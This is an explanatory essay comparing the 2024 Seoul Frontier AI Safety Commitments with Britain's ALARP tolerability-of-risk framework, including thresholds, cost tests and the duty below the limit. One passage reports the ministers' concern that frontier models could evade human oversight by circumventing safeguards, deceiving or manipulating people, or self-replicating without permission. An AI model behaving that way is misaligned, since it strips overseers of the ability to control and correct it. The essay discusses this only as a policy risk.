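# The Seoul AI commitments and the risk below the intolerable line

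## What did companies and governments promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. They cover frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to publish a document showing how it would stay below those thresholds. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they said they planned to identify thresholds too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the effort to define intolerable-risk thresholds for AI to these two documents.

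A threshold of this kind marks the point where risk is too high, and a company whose risk is below it may owe nothing more. British safety regulators expect more. They sort risks into three regions: intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. In the tolerable region, they expect whoever creates the risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that for a British nuclear plant, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The British scheme appears in neither Seoul text, so whether the signatories accepted a similar duty to keep reducing risk below the threshold depends on their exact wording.

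### Who signed

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit, six months after the first at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the sixteen companies. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

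On 7 February 2025, three days before the follow-up summit opened in Paris, British officials added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that day that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined. These four brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

Governments signed two texts of their own. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, a broad statement of aims in which they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" without adding to them. The Ministerial Statement of 22 May has more signatories and contains the passages on thresholds. Its signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, India, South Korea, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China sent representatives to the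 summit and joined the discussions that day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it did not sign the statement.

Neither the company pledge nor the Ministerial Statement is legally binding. In the House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* debate (2024) on 23 May, Chris Bryant, speaking for the opposition, asked what legal force the governments' thresholds would have in Britain and whether AI companies were still "marking their own homework". Saqib Bhatti, the junior technology minister, conceded that "these are voluntary agreements" and said the government would legislate "when the time is right". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had welcomed the company pledge in the UK government's announcement but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

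### Risk, thresholds and safety frameworks

Both texts rely on a few terms from risk management. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A rare but catastrophic harm can therefore count as a serious risk, and so can a minor but common one.

A risk threshold is a limit stated in those same terms. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries specify the numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold can also set a separate limit for each level of severity.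 A regulator might, for instance, accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills ten people, but only 1 in a million of one that kills a thousand. Both limits allow an expected one thousandth of a death a year, and a regulator who thinks one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths can set the second limit lower.

A capability threshold defines a limit by what a model can do, such as give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. But capability is easier to assess, because evaluators can set a model tasks and see how it does, whereas the probability that somebody will use the model to kill people depends on how many people want to, what else they would need, and whether the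 safeguards hold.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of risk from AI are still unreliable. They recommend a compromise in which a company first decides what level of risk it would accept. It then models how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and uses the result to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed that level and the safeguards that would bring it back down. The company relies mainly on these capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions. When they wrote, a month after the summit, AI companies had begun to define capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

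Residual risk is the risk a model still poses once safeguards are in place. It depends on those safeguards as well as on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a model can help a novice with a biological weapon, but its developer filters dangerous requests, vets users and monitors their accounts. The model still has the capability, but the residual risk may be much lower than if anyone could use the model freely.

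A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes its thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. Bengio and colleagues say these documents consist mostly of "if-then commitments", in which the developer agrees to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated capability. Under the frameworks, developers commonly test a model's capabilities before mitigation. After mitigation, they either analyse the residual risk or make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. A few companies had published such documents before Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine frameworks with capability thresholds, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese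 ones, had not produced the framework they had promised to publish, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### The company pledge

In the preamble to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the companies promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". They also promise to show how they have done this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. Their approaches may change as the science develops, and if they do, the companies will publish updates and explain why.

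The preamble also lists existing good practices that the companies say they will follow. These include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do.

Eight numbered paragraphs follow. The first five concern the management of risk, the sixth accountability, and the last two transparency.

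- I. The companies will assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", which means before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessments should consider what the model can do, the setting in which the company develops and deploys it, and how well mitigations work against foreseeable use and misuse. They should also take in outside evaluations where appropriate, such as those by independent testers or home governments.
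- II. They will set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will assess whether a model has breached one, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". Trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, should have a say in where the thresholds lie, and the thresholds should fit international agreements that those governments have joined. Each company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose intolerable risk.
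- III. They will explain how they will identify and apply mitigations "to keep risks within defined thresholds". The examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.
- IV. They will set out what they intend to do if a model's risks "meet or exceed the pre-defined thresholds". They will develop and deploy it further only if, by their own assessment, "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Where no mitigation can keep the risk below that level, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
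- V. They will "continually invest" in their ability to do all of the above. This should include processes for checking whether mitigations are adequate, and for finding further ones "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". The companies will also contribute to emerging best practice, international standards and science on AI risk, and take account of them.
- VI. They will keep to paragraphs I to V, and to that end will build and review internal governance and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".
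- VII. They will tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Trusted actors, including home governments, should still receive the more detailed information as appropriate.
- VIII. They will explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it.

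A note at the end of the commitments allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context, or "other relevant risk factors". A company can therefore satisfy paragraph II with a capability threshold, a risk threshold or a mixture, with the condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A second note defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. A third defines frontier AI by comparison with "the most advanced models". An earlier British definition used the phrase "today's most advanced models", and Koessler and colleagues point out that without "today's" the frontier moves as models improve.

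Under paragraph IV, each company judges whether its own residual risk is low enough. Nearly two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that there was no established mechanism for validating such decisions before a developer releases a model.

### The Ministerial Statement

The governments' text covers innovation and inclusion as well as safety, and only a few of its paragraphs bear on thresholds. The full text is in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognise their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of commercially or publicly available frontier AI in their own jurisdictions. They see an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also acknowledge a role, together with companies, civil society, academics and the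 international community, in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". The criteria they suggest for assessing risk include a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities, its safeguards and how well these withstand attack, foreseeable uses and misuses, the deployment context, and the model's reach.

The ministers name two kinds of severe risk in the next two paragraphs. The first, in paragraph 1.3, is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The ministers affirm that it is important to act consistently with existing law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. They add that assessing risk may involve defining and measuring the capabilities that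 could pose severe risks "in context and without appropriate mitigations".

The other, in paragraph 1.4, is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do so by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers want more empirical data on highly agentic models, which can act with little supervision. They also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models" and propose to work with developers on safeguards, such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight.

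In paragraph W3, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the model capabilities that could pose severe risks. They do so "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France. They don't say what would happen if a model reached such a threshold, and these paragraphs contain no equivalent of the companies' promise not to develop or deploy. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), no single, universally accepted set of such thresholds existed as of January 2026.

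The UK government described the outcome more firmly than the ministers had. It announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", a phrase that is not in the Ministerial Statement. In another announcement, it also used new wording for the companies' thresholds, describing them as the point at which developers "would consider risks unmanageable". Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in the announcement of 21 May, called them "red lines".

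The companies wrote of "intolerable" risks and the ministers of "severe" ones, and readers have disagreed about whether these are the same threshold. Raman and colleagues equate them, saying that the governments announced their intent to define the same thresholds as the companies. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, distinguished between them when the summit closed. She said companies were to establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together to set "thresholds where risks become severe".

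## How does Britain's tolerability-of-risk framework work?

Britain's framework combines a legal duty with a regulator's policy. The duty, which comes from an Act of Parliament and court decisions, is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The policy suggests where the boundaries lie between the intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, devised the policy in the 1980s for nuclear power stations and later extended it to the other industries it oversees. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also treats ALARP as law and the three regions as the policy of HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which succeeded HSE's nuclear division.

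### From a coal mine to a nuclear power station

The legal test for what is "reasonably practicable" dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE calls the key case in its guidance to inspectors. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road inside a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said that the term was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could omit the safeguard only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

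The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put a duty of this kind on whoever controls a work activity, to protect both workers and the public. Health and safety law often uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE considers to require the same tests as ALARP. The duty applies before anyone comes to harm. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk", in the part of the Act that protects the public, means the possibility of danger, not only actual danger.

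Weighing a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it sets no upper limit, because a large enough sacrifice could excuse any risk. The limit came from nuclear regulation. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. Many experts at the time believed that risk estimates were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand.

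HSE replied in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and invited comments. Michael Barnes QC then examined the document closely at the inquiry into another proposed station, at Hinkley Point, and HSE published a revised edition in 1992. By then it was increasingly applying the same approach to other major industrial hazards. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it set out a general version of the approach for all the risks the 1974 Act covers.

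### Tolerable does not mean acceptable

In the 1992 edition, HSE distinguished accepting a risk from tolerating it. Accepting a risk means being ready to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. Calling a risk "tolerable" therefore implies a duty to keep it under review and reduce it further if possible.

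HSE described three tests that regulators apply to an industrial risk. The first is whether the risk is so great, or its outcome so unacceptable, that they must refuse it altogether. The second is whether the risk is already so small that no further precaution is necessary. If it falls between these extremes, the third test is whether the operator has reduced it to the lowest practicable level, given the benefits of accepting it and the cost of reducing it further. HSE calls this middle region tolerable.

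For some hazards, such as radioactive materials, asbestos and lead, HSE described a two-step rule. The regulator first sets a just tolerable level of personal exposure, which nobody may exceed. The law then requires each employer to reduce exposure to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable and, HSE wrote, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable".

The rules on hazardous chemicals worked this way when HSE wrote its 2001 document. For substances that could do serious harm and had no identifiable safe level of exposure, regulators set a maximum exposure limit. They based it on what was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers in work where exposure was easier to control could meet the limit with little effort, but they still had to reduce exposure below it as far as was reasonably practicable.

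In 2001, HSE explained why it had not relied on a limit or a cost test alone, describing three kinds of criterion used by regulators elsewhere. The first gives every person a right to a certain level of protection, usually through a fixed limit. Used alone, it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost. The second compares the costs and benefits of each safeguard but sets no upper bound on risk. The third requires state-of-the-art controls whatever they cost, and would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's framework sets a fixed upper limit on risk and relies mainly on comparing costs and benefits below it, with technical standards playing a part throughout.

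### The numerical limits

HSE has proposed numbers only for risks of death. It calls them guidelines to apply with common sense and accepts that regulators may need to adapt them.

| What the number marks | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Upper limit for a single accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 |
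| Broadly acceptable level for an individual, worker or public | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already accepted. In 1992 it judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It observed that people demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them than for risks they choose. The broadly acceptable level of one in a million was about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home.

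HSE based its limit for accidents with many deaths on the case of Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood near a large population. HSE studied the danger, Parliament discussed the reports, and after safety improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE proposed the limit for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex next to a housing estate, and warned that it might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

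A regulator can also set a stricter standard for new plant without changing the general limit. At the Hinkley Point inquiry, Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. HSE kept the limit for all industry at 1 in 10,000, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because modern designs could broadly achieve it.

HSE wrote in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. The death rate among construction workers in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. For such an industry, the legal pressure to become safer comes almost entirely from the duty that applies below the limit.

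HSE does not decide every case by the numbers alone, because it also considers what it calls societal concerns. These arise when a danger could kill many people at once, threatens vulnerable people such as children, or inspires particular dread. In the late 1990s, a member of the public's yearly risk of dying from a fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning caused by gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable level. Some of these deaths happened because landlords, often renting to young people, had avoided the cost of simple safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average risk.

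Above the upper limit, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Emergency crews, for example, may have to take intolerable risks for a short time to save lives. Outright bans are rare, but Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so difficult to control.

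### The duty continues in the broadly acceptable region

A reader of the 1992 edition could conclude that the duty ended at the lower level. In it, HSE wrote that risks below the middle region "need not claim attention" and that the regulator need not ask for further improvement if it was satisfied that operators would achieve such low levels in practice.

The 2001 document is more careful. HSE said that it would not usually require further action in the broadly acceptable region unless reasonably practicable measures were available, but that operators must still reduce risks "wherever it is reasonably practicable to do so". The lower level therefore marks where the regulator can usually turn its attention elsewhere, but it does not end the operator's legal duty.

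The Office for Nuclear Regulation has applied the same principle. According to the UK government's review, the regulator sets two figures for each of nine safety targets. A new plant should at least meet the higher figure, the basic safety level. At the lower figure, the basic safety objective, the regulator considers that further scrutiny would waste its resources. An operator may be justified in stopping short of the objective if going further is not reasonably practicable, but the law requires it to do better than the objective if it reasonably can.

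### How much must an operator spend?

The test of gross disproportion can be written as a ratio:

cost of the safeguard ÷ value of the harm it prevents

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains that, under British law, an operator may refuse a safeguard only if the ratio of its costs to its benefits exceeds a "disproportion factor". This factor is above 1, so the operator may have to adopt a safeguard that a simple comparison of costs and benefits would reject. Its size depends on how likely and how serious the harm is.

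HSE has no formula for this factor. According to HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. The factor was up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The UK government's review found that the usual practice in nuclear regulation has been a factor of 10 at the basic safety level and 1 at the basic safety objective.

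The factor rises because HSE thinks operators should make a greater effort where people are in greater danger. HSE wrote in 1992 that an operator just below the upper limit may have to go to considerable expense for even a marginal reduction in risk, while near the lower level it may not be worth spending anything. No court has ruled on whether the factor should rise this way. HSE infers that it should from Lord Justice Tucker's remark about the weight of cost, and adds that a higher factor helps to compensate for imprecise estimates where an error would cause the most deaths.

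The operator carries the burden of proof, because the *Edwards* judgment requires the defendant to demonstrate gross disproportion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for sites with major chemical hazards and has since withdrawn, sums up the task in two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An operator that has never looked for further measures cannot answer either question. To answer the first, the operator lists possible measures. It must then adopt each one that looks reasonable on engineering grounds, unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

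HSE also restricts what an operator may count as a cost. Installation, operation, maintenance and lost production can count, but the operator must subtract any savings that the safeguard brings. The operator may not use the price of a luxury version when a standard one would do, or argue that it cannot afford the measure. HSE ignores a company's size and finances because otherwise a company in financial trouble could lawfully expose its workers to a danger that a richer rival had to remove. If several options pass the cost test, the operator must choose the one that leaves the lowest risk, even if another is much cheaper and only slightly less safe.

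### Good practice comes before calculation

Most operators never calculate a ratio. HSE expects them to start with relevant good practice, which is the set of precautions it accepts as reducing a given risk to ALARP. HSE takes these mainly from legislation, approved codes of practice and government guidance, and may also use technical standards or guidance from industry bodies. It assumes that whoever established the practice has already struck the right balance between cost and risk. Operators must normally follow good practice whatever their own estimates of the risk. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place even when someone uses the machine only briefly.

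An operator cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE warns that what everyone in an industry does is not necessarily good practice. New technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable, so the regulator and the operator have to keep the standard up to date.

There may be no established good practice for a new or poorly understood hazard, or for a major investment in safety. The operator then has to assess the risk, identify its options and compare their costs and benefits explicitly.

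### A worked example

Suppose a chemical company could install a safeguard that would avert 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in total. If averting a death is worth £2 million, the safeguard is worth £0.4 million. It would cost £1.2 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.

The round figure of £2 million is close to the official one. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this represents the loss of life, and the rest is financial. At that value the safeguard is worth about £453,000 and the ratio falls to 2.7. Discounting future benefits at the 1.5% a year that HSE recommends for safety brings the ratio back up to about 3.1.

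Whether the company must pay depends on how much risk the people near the plant already face. If 200 neighbours share the danger equally, the safeguard would reduce each person's risk of death by 1 in 20,000 a year. Each must therefore have faced at least that much risk beforehand, which is half the upper limit for the public. If HSE applied its factor of 10 for high public risks, the company would have to spend up to £4 million, so it could not refuse a £1.2 million safeguard.

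If 5,000 neighbours shared the same total danger instead, the safeguard would reduce each person's risk by 1 in 500,000 a year. If this were nearly all the risk they faced from the plant, they would already be close to the broadly acceptable level. With a factor of 2 for low public risks, the company would have to spend at most £0.8 million, and it could argue that spending £1.2 million was grossly disproportionate.

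Even that argument might fail. HSE notes that estimates in such an analysis can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a ratio of 3 is only one and a half times the permitted 2. The result would not be compelling unless the company had used suitably cautious figures. If the safeguard were already good practice, the company would need to install it, or something at least as effective, whatever the ratio.

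HSE's own example leads to a much smaller sum. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less badly. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using values from 2003, HSE calculates that eliminating the danger would be worth £9,283. It considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, so the most it might reasonably have to spend is about £93,000. The sum is small because the calculation multiplies the harm by its probability. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000 a year, the benefit would be a hundred times larger, so a reliable answer depends heavily on being able to estimate the probability of a rare disaster.

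### Review and outside judgement

In 2001, HSE made periodic review one of the conditions for tolerating a risk, because a safeguard that is too expensive at first may later become cheap. Operators have to check whether new knowledge or techniques have made further reductions reasonably practicable.

Nuclear operators faced a formal version of this requirement. HSE explained in 1992 that to run a station beyond an agreed period, operators had to show that it was still as safe as its designers intended, identify anything that would limit its life, and compare the station with modern standards. If an old reactor fell short of a modern standard, the operator had to justify keeping it open and make whatever improvements were reasonably practicable. Eventually the improvements would cost more than the operator was willing to pay, or the regulator would require the plant to close.

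The operator is responsible for safety and makes the case that its risks are ALARP, but it does not have the final say. Nuclear inspectors could withhold a licence, refuse consent for a particular operation, or direct the operator to act. Industry helped nominate the commission that oversaw HSE, but the law prevented that commission from telling HSE how to decide an individual licensing or enforcement case. For major chemical sites and other industries that must submit a safety case, inspectors can reject one that does not show that risks are ALARP. If an operator and HSE disagree about what the law requires, the courts decide. HSE left Parliament and the public to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified its risks.

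Parts of the framework may soon change for nuclear power. In November 2025, the UK government's review found that regulators and operators had come to apply ALARP too stringently, and recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with one of proportionality. It also proposed that regulators treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless they have strong and compelling reasons not to. That would largely end the duty that HSE preserved for such risks in 2001. Lord Mance had already criticised the gross disproportion test in *Baker v Quantum*, a Supreme Court case discussed by the law firm Burges Salmon, calling it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

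Ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent expert panel would review the tolerability framework. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the government's clarification of its risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

### Seven features of the framework

The framework has seven main features, and a scheme for managing another kind of risk could adopt some of them without the rest:

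1. **Upper limit.** Above this level, the operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, save in exceptional circumstances.
2. **Lower level.** Below this level, the regulator does not usually press for more.
3. **Duty between them.** An operator that has met the upper limit must keep looking for ways to reduce the risk, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable.
4. **Cost test.** The operator may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.
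5. **Burden of proof.** The operator has to show that it has done enough.
6. **Periodic review.** The operator repeats the exercise as knowledge, technology and standards change.
7. **Outside judge.** A regulator, and ultimately a court, can overrule the operator's view of what is reasonable.

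## Do the company commitments require anything once risk is below the threshold?

Even when risk is below the threshold, the companies have promised to keep assessing their models, monitor how close each one is to the threshold, invest in better safeguards and follow current best practice. But they do not promise to reduce a risk that is already below the threshold. They undertake to find additional safeguards only in paragraph V, and only "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". Readers would have to infer any wider duty from other parts of the pledge.

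### The pledge beside the British framework

The thresholds in paragraph II are the upper limit on risk. Under paragraph III, they are also the target for a company's safeguards, which are meant to keep risks "within defined thresholds".

Under paragraph IV, once a model reaches a threshold, a company may carry on only if the residual risk would stay below that threshold. When a risk is below its own upper limit, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also expects the operator to have made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

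Paragraph V covers changes in risk over time. If a company relies on a filter to block dangerous requests and users find a way round it, the company needs another safeguard once the risk climbs back to the limit. Paragraph V does not require another safeguard if the filter holds and the risk stays just under the limit.

The table compares the pledge, as archived by AGORA, with the seven features of the British framework.

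| British feature | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| Upper limit | Yes. Each company sets thresholds (II) and stops if it cannot keep risk below them (IV). |
| Lower level | None. |
| Duty between them | Only to keep risk from reaching the upper limit (III, V). |
| Cost test | None for safeguards. |
| Burden of proof | Partial. Companies explain how they chose their thresholds (II) and report on how they carry out the pledge (VII). They need not explain why they did no more. |
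| Periodic review | Partial. Companies monitor their models and safeguards (II, V) and review their internal governance (VI). |
| Outside judge | None. Companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part (VIII). |

The pledge's only proportionality test, in paragraph VII, applies to what a company may keep from the public, not to whether it may refuse a safeguard.

### The case for an implied middle region

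The word "intolerable" suggests that some risks are tolerable. If they are tolerable in HSE's sense, a company that reports a risk just below the threshold must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, however, connects intolerable-risk thresholds with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as so bad that states must prohibit them instead of managing them. Those treaties have no tolerable region just below the line. They are an imperfect match for the pledge, because a company may exceed a threshold and still proceed if it mitigates the risk, whereas a state may not keep chemical weapons however well it guards them.

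Industry usage doesn't support the British meaning either. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds in one sentence as boundaries for "acceptable levels of risk" and as part of a process to keep risks within "tolerable levels". HSE had insisted that "acceptable" and "tolerable" mean different things. The word "intolerable" is therefore weak evidence for a second duty.

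The promise to monitor how close a model is to the threshold is better evidence that risk below it still matters, since a company would have little reason to measure the gap if every risk below the threshold were equally satisfactory. But the company might measure it only to avoid crossing the threshold. A model's capabilities can grow during training, and a company may need months to prepare new safeguards, so evaluators need warning. Monitoring for this purpose would require the company to be ready to act, but not to reduce the risk in the meantime.

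In paragraph V, the companies also promise to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk, including the effectiveness of their mitigations. This applies even when no model is near a threshold. Although it would be odd for a company to pay for better safeguards and then leave them off a model they would make safer, the investment is meant to carry out paragraphs I to IV, where the safeguards are for staying below the thresholds. As models become more capable, a company may need better safeguards just to stay under the same limit.

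Another possible basis for a second duty is the companies' pledge in Paragraph V to "take into account" international standards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, describes the ALARP principle. They add that in safety-critical industries, the case for releasing a product often includes showing that the risk could not reasonably be reduced further. A company that followed this practice would accept something close to the British duty. But the pledge refers to standards on AI risk, and it commits companies only to take them into account, not to comply with them. Ziosi and colleagues also report that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems, which perform a limited range of tasks.

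Paragraph IV also leaves room for a further duty. The companies will proceed with a model that has reached a threshold "only if" they assess that residual risks would stay below it. This makes low residual risk necessary for going ahead without making it sufficient. The pledge does not require companies to adopt every cheap safeguard, but a company could add that requirement without contradicting it.

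The preamble offers the strongest support for the view that the commitments require something even below the threshold. In it, the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices related to frontier AI safety", without mentioning thresholds. A company whose models all fell far below its limits would still have promised to red-team them, protect unreleased weights and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Some of these practices reduce risk directly, and others reveal weaknesses that the company can fix.

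Between an upper and a lower risk threshold, the only requirement could be to follow best practice. According to Koessler and colleagues, many industries require risk in this range to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but in theory another criterion could apply, such as using the best available technology. British operators also usually have to adopt good practice before anyone calculates costs and benefits. On this view, the preamble already requires something at every level of risk, and it could require more as practice improves.

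The commitment to follow current best practice still falls short of a general duty to reduce risk. The listed practices include labelling AI-generated content and using AI to address the world's great challenges, neither of which has much to do with how close a model is to a severe-risk threshold. The list is open-ended, but nobody has the job of deciding what else counts as best practice. A company that has adopted the recognised practices can stop looking for better ones, whereas HSE wanted its procedures to "compel employers to be always on the look-out to do better".

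### The case against

The most serious difficulty with reading the pledge as having a middle region is that it has no cost test. A duty to keep reducing risk has to end somewhere, and Britain uses the gross disproportion test to set that point. Without such a rule, the duty would either continue until the risk was zero or end whenever the company chose. It is hard to believe that sixteen companies accepted an unlimited duty without mentioning it, and a duty that a company can end at will adds nothing to the pledge.

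It matters less that the Seoul pledge has no lower level, because the British legal duty existed before HSE set its lower level and still applies below it. The pledge could have included the same duty without setting a lower level.

A single threshold does not by itself imply any duty to reduce risk further once the risk is below it, so the natural place to stop is just below the threshold. In what Koessler and colleagues describe as the simplest use of a risk threshold, a company may choose whichever safety measures it likes, as long as it brings the risk below the threshold before proceeding. They present ALARP as a different arrangement with two thresholds.

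Ziosi and colleagues describe risk mitigation in general as reducing risk until it is acceptable. If companies treat "not intolerable" as "acceptable", as the Frontier Model Forum's usage suggests, they have no more mitigation to do once risk is below the threshold.

The Seoul pledge could also have easily stated the second duty. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published seven months after Seoul and quoted by Raman and colleagues, had separate wording for "appropriately mitigating risk that is below an unacceptable level". That draft would have required developers to say when they would stop work because their safeguards did not mitigate this risk appropriately, even if they kept it below the unacceptable level. The Seoul pledge has no equivalent.

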